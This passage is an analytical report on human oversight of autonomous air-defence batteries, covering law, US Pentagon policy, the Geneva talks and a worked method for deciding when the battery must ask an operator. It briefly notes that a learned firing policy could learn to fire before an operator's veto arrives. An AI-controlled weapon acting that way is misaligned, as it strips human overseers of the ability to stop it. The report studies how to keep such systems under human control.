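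States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. Suppose a drone approaches the airfield from the east, over the village. If the crew waits until it has passed the houses, less debris will fall on the village, and the drone will still be 60 seconds from the runway. A cruise missile at the same point would be 12 seconds away, and a rocket 6. Waiting is clearly feasible against the drone, but it would leave almost no margin against the rocket, because the interceptor needs 4 seconds to reach its target. The crew may therefore fire at the rocket earlier if the expected harm to the village is not excessive.

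Whether harm is excessive depends on what the shot achieves. Stopping a rocket bound for the base's living quarters could justify some risk to the village, but if the rocket will land in an empty field, even a small risk from debris may be too much because stopping it achieves almost nothing. The protocol also requires defenders, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, so the planners who chose the battery's position had legal duties before anyone switched it on.

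None of these duties protects the base's own military helicopters. The rules on attacks mainly protect civilians, and a crew that shoots down a friendly military aircraft by honest mistake does not break them, so protection against fratricide has to come from policy, safety rules and orders.

### How much human intervention the law implies

Humanitarian law does not specify how often a human must intervene. The argument that it implies a minimum level of intervention starts from the fact that its duties fall on people. In December 2025 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) issued draft rules, the *Rolling text* (2025). The draft records provisional agreement that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Even if engineers programmed a defensive battery to predict where debris will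 land, a person would have to judge whether the likely harm is excessive.

It is harder to say when that person has to judge. The protocol requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. On a strict reading, somebody must keep watch for as long as the weapon can fire, because nothing can become apparent if nobody is watching. On a looser reading, a commander who could foresee the battery's effects made the necessary judgement at 22:00, and the duty to cancel applies only if someone learns something new. Türkiye's position at the CCW in September 2026 was close to the looser reading. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every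 phase of a weapon's use.

In practice, the word "feasible" resolves much of this dispute. The airfield's operator has ample time to check a single drone. A commander who lets the battery fire on one unchecked has passed up a feasible precaution and would need a good reason, such as a shortage of crew or a swarm too large to check. Nobody can check a rocket before the deadline to fire, so the law cannot require it. The commander must then verify beforehand, by studying the test results, clearing the airspace and keeping the period short. No treaty spells out this interpretation, but it fits the wording better than a fixed rule requiring human approval for every shot or for none.

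Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. Many of its rules on attacks bind other states as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as a legal duty. States disagree about how far customary law extends. Türkiye's delegate said that accepting the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) text did not mean accepting its wording as settled customary law.

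### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs how the US armed forces develop, buy and use autonomous weapons. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, first issued the directive in 2012. The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level. An inspector could not tell from the phrase alone whether the battery's night setting is acceptable.

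A weapon must also complete its engagements within the period, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. This is an intervention threshold, but the commander decides where to set it. In the night setting, the battery would have to stop or request input at 06:00, when its authorised period ends. The time and area limits would not require it to request input at 04:00, when an unscheduled medical helicopter flies in.

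The directive also covers mistakes against one's own side, which the law on attacks leaves out. Its aim is to minimise unintended engagements, which include the use of force against any person or object that commanders or operators did not intend to target, such as a friendly helicopter. This means reducing such engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive does not specify what level is acceptable.

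Operators must have controls that a trained person can readily understand. The display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

### The exemption for defending bases and ships

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials at each of two stages, before formal development and before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

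In approval mode, the airfield battery would count as semi-autonomous because an operator selects each target. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review only if they have no mode in which they are designed to work autonomously. The battery also has a veto mode and a pre-authorised mode, so it needs another ground for exemption even if its crew never leaves approval mode.

The directive exempts a weapon used for local defence of an installation if its intended use meets all the conditions in this table.

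| Condition | Barrage setting: rockets only, ten minutes | Night setting: all threats, eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can intervene and end engagements before damage becomes unacceptable | Met if the crew can stop the battery after a wrong shot | Met on the same condition, though only a staffed post makes it real |
| The weapon selects and engages materiel targets | Met | Met for drones, cruise missiles and rockets |
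| It provides local, static defence of an installation with personnel | Met | Met |
| It intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks | Met: 10 seconds' warning | Doubtful for a single drone with 200 seconds' warning |

Similar conditions apply to the defence of ships and vehicles with people aboard. For uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, the directive does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, so a weapon protecting a drone boat could qualify even against slow threats. The weapon can also be away from the base it defends, as long as it is on the same defensive network.

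Some of the conditions are less strict than they appear. The definition of "operator-supervised" describes the weapon's design and does not mention whether anyone is at the controls. It also refers to unacceptable damage rather than to each shot, so a weapon whose crew can stop the second interceptor but not the first probably satisfies it. The directive's glossary defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation". For "materiel" it refers readers to a separate Pentagon dictionary, so the directive alone does not settle whether a crewed attack helicopter is a materiel target.

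The exemption removes only the senior review. The battery would still have to meet the standard of human judgement and pass testing and a legal review. The military would also have to train the operators and record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption. Commanders would need specific approval to use it outside the exempt purposes, for example to fire on trucks along the perimeter road.

The exemption has a gap for learned systems because it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, not on the algorithm that controls firing. Suppose engineers give the battery a trained firing policy, which could learn to fire before the operator's veto arrives. If senior officials had approved the original battery, an algorithm change large enough to take it outside that approval would require a new review. If the original battery was exempt, the same change requires no senior review as long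 as the battery still defends the base on the same terms. A policy that fires before the operator can intervene arguably makes the battery ineligible for the exemption, but that argument is available only if testing has already revealed the behaviour.

Outsiders can see little of how the senior review works. As of 2019, no weapon had needed to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

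### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews afterward, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The deadline fell on 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Anyone relying on the exemption should check the Pentagon's directives website for a version later than January 2023.

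The Pentagon has also sped up approvals for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay endangers a base under drone attack, but an interim approval may field a learned classifier before anyone knows how it handles that base's traffic. The memo does not change the rules on operational use.

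Military doctrine is also moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document. Its report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage saying that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx can do both without a human order, so the statement can be accurate only if it excludes older, rule-based weapons, the kind that most often fires this way.

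Congress may turn some of this policy into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill to keep lethal force under human authority. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A provision at that stage is not yet law, but if Congress enacts it, the Pentagon could no longer change the requirement by rewriting its own directive.

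### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also try to limit how their software is used through their terms of sale. In early 2026 the Department of War and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, had a dispute over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The same article reports that NSPM-11 bans vendors from cutting off the military's access to their AI. A supplier's terms are therefore a fragile safeguard, at least when the customer is a government that can change procurement rules.

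Whether such a refusal would cover a missile battery depends on what "autonomous" means. Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so its definition includes Phalanx in veto mode. Phalanx in that mode would not count as "fully autonomous" if the term means that nobody supervises the weapon. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights when militaries deploy them. A contract meant to permit missile defence but rule out unsupervised attacks on people should therefore describe both uses explicitly.

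### The rules agreed in Geneva

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of negotiation. It contains "elements of an instrument", which are draft contents for a possible agreement that could be a treaty or something weaker. A Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026) during the negotiations described the planned text as non-binding. Türkiye's delegate said that the word "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has.

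The elements cover defensive weapons. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the group's understanding that its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered wording based on purpose but did not adopt it. The airfield battery would therefore qualify even if it only ever fired at rockets. The word "lethal" would not exclude it either, since under the December 2025 draft a weapon could qualify even if its users only destroyed objects with it.

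The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category. A weapon appears to fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have themselves selected the group, such as a particular enemy formation, but it still meets the description if they name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to engage. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, between a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a model of aircraft. Both battery settings specify categories, so both count as autonomous.

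A weapon that fits the description is still lawful, but the group's measures apply to it. Delegations changed the wording between the December draft and the adopted report. In the draft, the measures that matter most for a defensive battery were:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
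- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- operation within a defined perimeter and only against military objects

The night setting limits the targets, the hours and the area, but not the number of engagements. If the classifier began to mistake the base's returning surveillance drones for attackers, the battery could shoot down all of them. A cap of three engagements would require the battery to stop after the third until a person approved more. The ban on changing mission parameters is not a problem at the airfield, because the classifier does not learn in the field and the commander sets the targets, area and period.

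Türkiye's delegate also recorded the understanding that paragraph 36D of the final text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, including for self-protection. The statement does not bind other states, but the December draft supports the same reading, because a limit on how many engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously implies that it may undertake some. On this reading, users may still operate the battery in its pre-authorised mode if they keep to the limits. The US directive instead exempts some weapons from the senior review because of their defensive use.

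Some states wanted a stronger text. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, Austria's delegate said the result was well below expectations, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and the group had deleted important paragraphs. The delegate did not identify those paragraphs, so the adopted report is a safer source than the draft for the wording of any particular limit.

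### What states and the Red Cross want

States accepted the report but disagreed about what should follow it. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full and that Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions or bans. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Under a commitment in those terms, a state could count almost any arrangement as control, including the night setting.

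China welcomed the report and supported further development of rules within the CCW. But in a 2022 working paper for the CCW talks, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features included the absence of human control throughout their operation and the impossibility of switching them off. A battery that its crew can shut down would have neither feature.

In earlier rounds of the talks, the United States favoured non-binding measures over a new treaty. Israel, whose forces use Iron Dome and Trophy, has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Neither country blocked the consensus in September. The elements do not specify their own legal force, so accepting them did not commit either government to a treaty.

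Many other states want to go further. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. That is just over half of the 128 states that bdnews24 lists as taking part in the talks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that would affect defensive weapons more directly. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under humanitarian law, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A cruise missile is a military objective by nature, while a farmhouse becomes one by use if soldiers fire from it.

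This restriction suits machines, because a sensor can detect a missile's shape and speed much more easily than it can determine what someone is using a building for. It would allow the battery to fire at rockets and cruise missiles without a human decision on each shot. Drones are harder to classify. If the enemy straps explosives to a commercial camera drone, one could argue either that the drone has become a weapon by nature or that only its use has changed. On the second view, the battery would need a human decision before firing at it. That requirement would do little harm if one drone attacked, but it could be disastrous if fifty did.

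The ICRC's proposed restriction on targets would allow the battery to engage an enemy attack helicopter autonomously, because the helicopter is military by nature. The proposed ban on targeting humans directly might forbid this, depending on whether "directly" covers people inside a military vehicle. If states adopt the proposals, they should settle this in the text, because Phalanx and Patriot can both engage crewed aircraft.

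### Two more years, and no decision on legal force

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Anews reported that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

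The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. That majority cannot impose a treaty through the CCW, which works by consensus, so Russia and other opponents can keep any instrument that comes out of it non-binding. Unless they change their position, states that want a treaty would have to negotiate it elsewhere, without them.

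## Deciding when a human must intervene

Neither the law nor Pentagon policy sets a numerical intervention threshold. The Department of Defense directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains none itself. A commander can work out a threshold in four steps, which cover the time a human has, how bad each kind of mistake would be, the circumstances that require a human regardless of how bad the mistakes would be, and the effect of many tracks arriving at once. All the numbers for the airfield battery are invented, and some of the ranges and speeds differ from those used earlier.

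### Step 1: how much time a human has

The time available for a human decision on a single track is:

(detection range − last safe range) ÷ closing speed − reserve

The last safe range is the closest distance at which destroying the object still protects the base. The reserve here is 20 seconds for every threat, which covers the machine's building and classifying of the track, the launch and flight of an interceptor, and a second shot if the first misses.

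| Threat | Detected at | To be stopped by | Closing speed | Flight time between the two | Left for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 km | 500 m | 50 m/s | 70 s | 50 s |
| Cruise missile | 15 km | 1 km | 250 m/s | 56 s | 36 s |
| Rocket | 5 km | 500 m | 300 m/s | 15 s | −5 s |

The operator needs 8 seconds to check a track, so a single drone or cruise missile leaves plenty of time. The rocket leaves too little, so the human must decide before it appears. An article in War on the Rocks argues that we should generally look for human judgement in these earlier decisions, because a human "in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. The argument holds for the rocket, and the barrage setting already requires the human to decide in advance. But this rocket is slower than the 400 metres per second minimum that would protect helicopters and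 transports, so the battery would have to recognise it by its ballistic arc.

The time left for the operator depends heavily on the inputs, so whoever sets the limits should ask where each one came from. If the reserve were only the 4 seconds of one interceptor's flight, the rocket would leave 11 seconds, enough for one check. A contractor who pads the reserve can therefore make human approval look impossible. If the commander moves the last safe range for cruise missiles out to 5 kilometres, so that debris lands short of the village, the operator's time falls from 36 seconds to 20. A drone that leaves 50 seconds over open ground leaves none if it first appears from behind a treeline at 1.5 kilometres, so the battery should calculate the time for each track from the point where the radar actually detected it.

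### Step 2: what each mistake costs

Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile. Suppose that missing a threat carries a loss of 1 and shooting down a friend carries a loss of 50. For simplicity, assume that every track is either hostile or friendly, which excludes neutral objects such as birds.

A battery that cannot refer the decision to a human must either hold fire or fire. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *p*, the chance that it lets a threat through. If it fires, the expected loss is 50(1 − *p*). Firing has the lower expected loss when 50(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 50/51, or about 0.980.

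If the battery asks an operator who misjudges 5 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of friendly ones, the delay adds 0.1 to the expected loss. The chance that the operator refuses to fire at a real threat adds 0.05*p*, and the chance that they approve a shot at a friend adds 0.05 × 50(1 − *p*). The total expected loss is 2.6 − 2.45*p*.

The two limits follow from setting this cost equal to each alternative:

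- **Hold or ask:** *p* = 2.6 − 2.45*p*, so *p* = 2.6/3.45, or about 0.754.
- **Ask or fire:** 50(1 − *p*) = 2.6 − 2.45*p*, so *p* = 47.4/47.55, or about 0.997.

The battery should hold fire below 0.754, ask between the two limits, and fire without asking above 0.997.

| Probability that the track is hostile | Cost of holding | Cost of asking | Cost of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.50** | 1.38 | 25.00 |
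| 0.9 | 0.90 | **0.40** | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | **0.17** | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.15 | **0.05** |

The battery does not request approval at 0.5, where the classification is most uncertain, because operators make mistakes. Half of such tracks are friends, and if an operator wrongly approves firing on one friend in 20, the expected harm from those mistakes outweighs the harm prevented by stopping the threats. The battery instead holds fire, keeps tracking the object and recalculates the probability as the object approaches. A drone at 0.5 at 4 kilometres may be at 0.9 by 3 kilometres, with 30 seconds still left to request approval.

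The rule comes from office software. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment when it was high. Horvitz derived both thresholds by comparing expected values, as here, and pointed out that they shift with circumstances. For example, an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is concentrating on something else. Similarly, a missed rocket at the airfield is worse when people are asleep in the living quarters.

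The limits also depend heavily on the operator. Suppose the operator still refuses 5 per cent of real threats but wrongly approves half of all friends, as someone who has come to trust the machine might. The expected loss from asking becomes 0.1 + 0.05*p* + 25(1 − *p*), or 25.1 − 24.95*p*. Asking is then better than holding only when *p* is above 25.1/25.95, about 0.967, and better than firing only when *p* is below 24.9/25.05, about 0.994. If the operator wrongly approves more than about 85 per cent of friends, asking is never the best option, because it adds delay and hardly any protection.

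On these numbers, a designer would be right to stop consulting a careless operator, but improving the operator's performance is worth far more than adjusting the limits to suit a poor one. At *p* = 0.9, the battery with the careless operator holds fire and lets nine threats through for every friend it spares, while the battery with the careful operator consults them and handles most threats and most friends correctly. The error rates in the formula have to come from measurements of real crews under realistic conditions.

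### Step 3: triggers that override the arithmetic

In some circumstances, a human should make the decision regardless of the value of *p* the battery calculates, because the formula's assumptions about either *p* or the consequences of a mistake no longer hold.

| Trigger | How the battery could detect it | Why the formula is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Possible crewed aircraft | Speed and size fit a helicopter or aeroplane, or the classifier gives that label some weight | A cost of 50 may suit a lost surveillance drone but not a crew |
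| Conflicting identity data | The classifier's label is "drone", but the track returns a friendly IFF reply or follows a filed flight path | One source is wrong, and *p* depends on which |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image or radar return resembles little in the training data | A learned classifier can give a confident answer about something it has never seen |
| Departure from the authorised area | The predicted interception point or the interceptor's path crosses the boundary | The commander's decision never covered that shot |
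| Unusual rate of fire | More engagements than the commander expected in the period | A fault may be repeating on every track |

The trigger for crewed aircraft is the easiest to defend with numbers. If the loss from shooting down a friendly helicopter is set at 1,000 instead of 50, and the operator is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the battery may fire without operator approval only when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds about 0.9998. Testers would need tens of thousands of realistic cases to establish a probability that high, so in practice firing should always require operator approval.

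US policy already includes the area trigger, because the directive requires a weapon to stop or get human input when it cannot stay within its limits. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, notes that it limited only the duration of an engagement. The 2023 version added a geographic limit and left room for others.

Every trigger also needs a default for when nobody answers in time. For a possible crewed aircraft, the default should be to hold fire. This is less dangerous than it sounds because helicopters and most aeroplanes are slow enough to give the operator time to look. Fast jets don't leave enough time, so the commander has to keep friendly ones away by other means.

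The default for the rate of fire is harder to set. If the battery stops after three shots until someone approves more, an enemy can send three cheap decoys and then the real attack. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposed framework for governing military AI, offers a more flexible limit. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for irreversibility, and the system must pause for new human authorisation when the running total reaches a budget set by the commander. At the airfield, the score could instead reflect the danger to friendly forces, since no shot is reversible. With a budget of 3, and scores of 0.1 for a shot at a rocket and 0.5 for a shot at a drone, the battery could engage 30 rockets or 6 drones before pausing. An enemy could still exhaust the budget with decoy drones, but would need more of them, and using decoy rockets would be expensive.

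### When the link to the human fails

A battery in veto mode must distinguish an operator who has no objection from one who has been cut off, because both are silent. Usually the console sends a regular signal, and the battery treats the link as lost if several signals in a row fail to arrive.

Arithmetic partly determines what the battery should do next. If no human can be reached, the single limit of 0.980 gives the lowest expected loss. The battery would then fire on its own at tracks between 0.980 and 0.997, which it would otherwise have referred to the operator. An enemy could therefore make the battery more dangerous to the base's own aircraft by jamming the link.

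The opposite choice is to stop firing. Under Sahoo's framework, a system that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until contact returns. This makes sense for the surveillance drones in Sahoo's scenario, which can keep watching. A missile battery, however, could track and aim at targets but not fire, so an enemy could disable the base's defence by jamming its communications.

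A better policy sets separate rules for rockets and for drones and cruise missiles. Rockets leave no time for a human to intervene even when the link works, so losing it removes little protection, and the battery can keep engaging them within the limits the commander set beforehand. For drones and cruise missiles, the commander can keep the stricter limit of 0.997 and require the battery to hold fire whenever any trigger applies. Both permissions should expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless the crew restores contact. Friendly aircraft need a way to learn that the link has failed and a standing order to leave the area when it does. Under this policy, the battery will let through some drones that an operator would have approved engaging, and the commander should accept that knowingly.

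The choice has become more important in US policy. Scharre points out that the 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were located with them and could, for example, shut them down by hand after a malfunction. The 2023 version dropped that condition for weapons on a defensive network. If the link to an unattended battery fails, no crew is there to cut the power, so what the battery does depends on the defaults that engineers built into it.

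### Step 4: mass attacks

The operator has 50 seconds when a single drone appears. If ten appear together, the operator has 5 seconds for each, less than the 8 seconds a check takes, and so can check at most six. Against cruise missiles, the 36 seconds allow four checks. A second operator doubles these numbers only if the two can divide the tracks without duplicating or missing any.

Drones that arrive one after another are easier to handle, at least for a while. If a new one appears every 10 seconds, the operator can keep up indefinitely. If one appears every 5 seconds, the operator falls another 3 seconds behind with each check. The operator finishes checking the fifteenth drone just as its 50 seconds run out, and finishes every later check too late.

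Long before that point, the delay cost of asking rises, because checking one track delays all the others. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who review AI output at work, ties this cost to the length of the queue. In the model, reviewers check fewer items as the queue grows, but they check more when errors do more harm or when checking is effective. For the battery, raising the delay cost from 0.1 to 0.5 narrows the band for asking to between 0.870 and 0.988. If the delay cost exceeds about 0.88, the band disappears and the battery returns to the single limit of 0.980.

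Instead of checking each track, an operator can approve a group with one decision. The Department of Defense directive treats this as semi-autonomous operation if the group consists of specific targets, not just a type of target. Under this rule, an operator who approves 20 numbered tracks approaching from the north has chosen the targets, whereas approving "all drones for the next ten minutes" only pre-authorises a type of target.

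Suppose 20 drones approach at once. For 15 of them, *p* is 0.995. For the other five it is 0.9, perhaps because they are flying slightly apart from the rest and the base has its own surveillance drones in the air. The operator has time for six decisions, and a decision on a whole group takes as long as one on a single track. The table uses the costs from step 2 and assumes that a group decision identifies no friendly drones and has no delay cost.

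| Procedure | What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by track | Operator checks the five doubtful tracks and one other; the battery holds fire on the remaining 14 | 16.1 |
| Approval of all 20 as one group | Battery fires at everything | 28.8 |
| Mixed approval | Operator approves the 15 clear tracks as a group and checks the five doubtful ones | 5.7 |

Approval by track fails because nearly all of the 14 unchecked drones get through. Approving everything fails because, on average, more than one friendly aircraft is shot down in every two such attacks. Mixed approval does much better than either, but it requires the battery to show the operator which tracks are doubtful, rather than 20 identical red symbols.

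Group approval should also cover a fixed list of tracks, so that an aircraft that joins the swarm later, such as a friendly drone returning home, needs a new decision. If two tracks cross and the software may have confused them, both should lose their approval until the operator has checked them again. The calculation of expected losses also assumes that mistakes on different tracks are independent. If the classifier misreads one friendly drone because of its new paint, it will probably misread every other drone with the same paint, and a single group decision could destroy all of them.

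### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called *learning to defer*, in which a system either makes a prediction itself or passes the case to a human expert. This work starts from a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag, describes the rule, which sets a penalty of 1 for a mistake and a constant penalty *c* for declining to answer. The system should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.1, the system answers only when it is at least 90 per cent confident.

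Chow's rule does not account for what happens after a case is handed to a person, so it would give the airfield the same limits whether the operator was careful or approved everything. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem so that the person's mistakes count too. Mozannar and Sontag then trained a classifier that could answer "defer" as well as the ordinary labels. Such a system can learn which cases its expert handles well. At the airfield, it might send the operator tracks with a clear camera image, where a person is good at telling a helicopter from a drone, but not those that are only a radar blip.

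Most of this early work assumed that an expert was always available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), by Alves and colleagues, sets a maximum workload for each expert and assigns each mistake its own penalty. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for deferring depends on the experts' workload, similar to the rising penalty for delay in step 4.

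*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models a social media platform where human reviewers cannot keep up with the posts. The proposed algorithm balances the harm from unreviewed posts against the delay from sending reviewers too many. It also addresses the lack of corrections on posts that it doesn't send to reviewers. The battery would have the same problem. If the airfield's operator checks only tracks between the two limits, nobody learns how often the battery is wrong above 0.997, where it fires alone. The crew should therefore review recordings of those engagements afterwards, and in quiet periods the battery should also refer some tracks outside the limits to the operator.

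These methods are better suited to analysing an air defence battery than to controlling it. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake and has thousands of reviewed cases a day to learn from, whereas an air defence crew cannot undo a mistaken engagement and may see few real attacks in a year. With a learned deferral rule, a trained model would also select which tracks a human sees, and an inspector could not look up the intervention threshold in a document. Engineers could instead apply the methods to exercise data to find where operators help most, then use the results to set fixed limits.

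### Can anyone put a price on a friend's life?

The most obvious objection to step 2 is that it puts a number on lives, and that 50 is arbitrary. Horvitz partly answers this by noting that designers may set the limits directly, without calculating how bad each error is, but that those limits still imply a ratio. If a battery that cannot consult a human fires above a probability of 0.9, whoever set that limit has judged hitting one friend to be as bad as missing nine threats. A limit of 0.99 raises that to 99 threats. A commander who refuses to state the ratio and then sets a limit has only hidden it from subordinates, and perhaps from himself. The Pentagon's directive contains the same trade-off in words, since its definition of minimising failures rules out doing so by "never engaging targets".

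This answer addresses only part of the objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that ethical critics object to handing lethal judgement to a machine at all, not only to the mistakes it might make. Changing *p* cannot resolve this objection, because the formula counts killing an enemy pilot as a success whenever the identification is right. The trigger for crewed aircraft addresses this concern by excluding such cases from the calculation.

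The law can also require a human check when the formula does not. At *p* = 0.998, the formula has the battery fire at a single drone without asking the operator, even if the operator is idle and has 50 seconds to look, which would pass up a feasible precaution. The limits should therefore be used to allocate operators' time when it is scarce, not to justify leaving out an operator who is available.

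### What if nobody knows *p*?

The other serious objection is that *p* is unknown. The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, but nothing guarantees that 99 per cent of the tracks it scores at 0.99 are hostile. Even an accurate classifier cannot supply *p* alone, because *p* also depends on how many drones and helicopters are flying. Suppose that the classifier recognises every drone but, as before, mislabels one in 1,000 of the 20 daily helicopter flights. In a quiet period with one enemy drone every ten days, it produces 0.1 correct drone labels a day and 0.02 false ones. The chance that a track labelled "drone" is hostile is then 0.1/0.12, or 83 per cent, and the battery should request human approval. During an offensive with ten drones a day, the chance for a track with the same label is 10/10.02, or 99.8 per cent, and the formula allows the battery to fire.

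The commander's estimate of the threat is part of the threshold, and that estimate can be badly wrong on the first day of an attack or the day after a ceasefire. Anyone who sets the limits should ask what the estimate is, when it was made and who is responsible for updating it.

The method can still be useful with a poor estimate of *p*, because one of the two possible errors is worse than the other. Suppose the battery estimates *p* at 0.998 and fires, when the true value is 0.98. Firing has an expected loss of 1.0, while asking the operator would have had an expected loss of 0.2. If the battery instead estimates *p* at 0.99 and asks, when the true value is 0.999, the expected loss is 0.15 rather than 0.05. The first error adds 0.8 to the expected loss, eight times the 0.1 added by the second. When *p* is uncertain and the operator has time, the commander should raise the upper limit so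 that the battery asks more often. Testers can also try a range of plausible values for *p* and the losses. If the recommendation stays the same across the range, the exact figures do not matter, and if it changes, a person should decide.

None of this makes the calculation reliable when an input is unlike anything in the tests, because the classifier's score then has no known relation to *p*. Only the trigger for unfamiliar inputs helps in that case.

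### Scoring human control

Some researchers want to measure human control as a whole and set a pass mark. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for weapons that attack computer networks. The score is a weighted sum of five ratings, each from 0 to 1: how well the state using the weapon understands it (weighted 0.25), how well the state can predict it (0.25) and override it (0.30), how much time the state has to intervene (0.10), and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards (0.10). The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that probability is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is wholly civilian.

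Nayak and colleagues chose the weights themselves and call them illustrative. They found no published survey of experts that could supply better ones. With these weights, a defensive weapon with full marks for everything except time, where it scored zero, would reach 0.90 and clear the 0.875 mark, although its operator could never act before the harm was done. They recognise that strength in one area can hide weakness in another, and they also require a separate check on each rating, which this weapon would fail.

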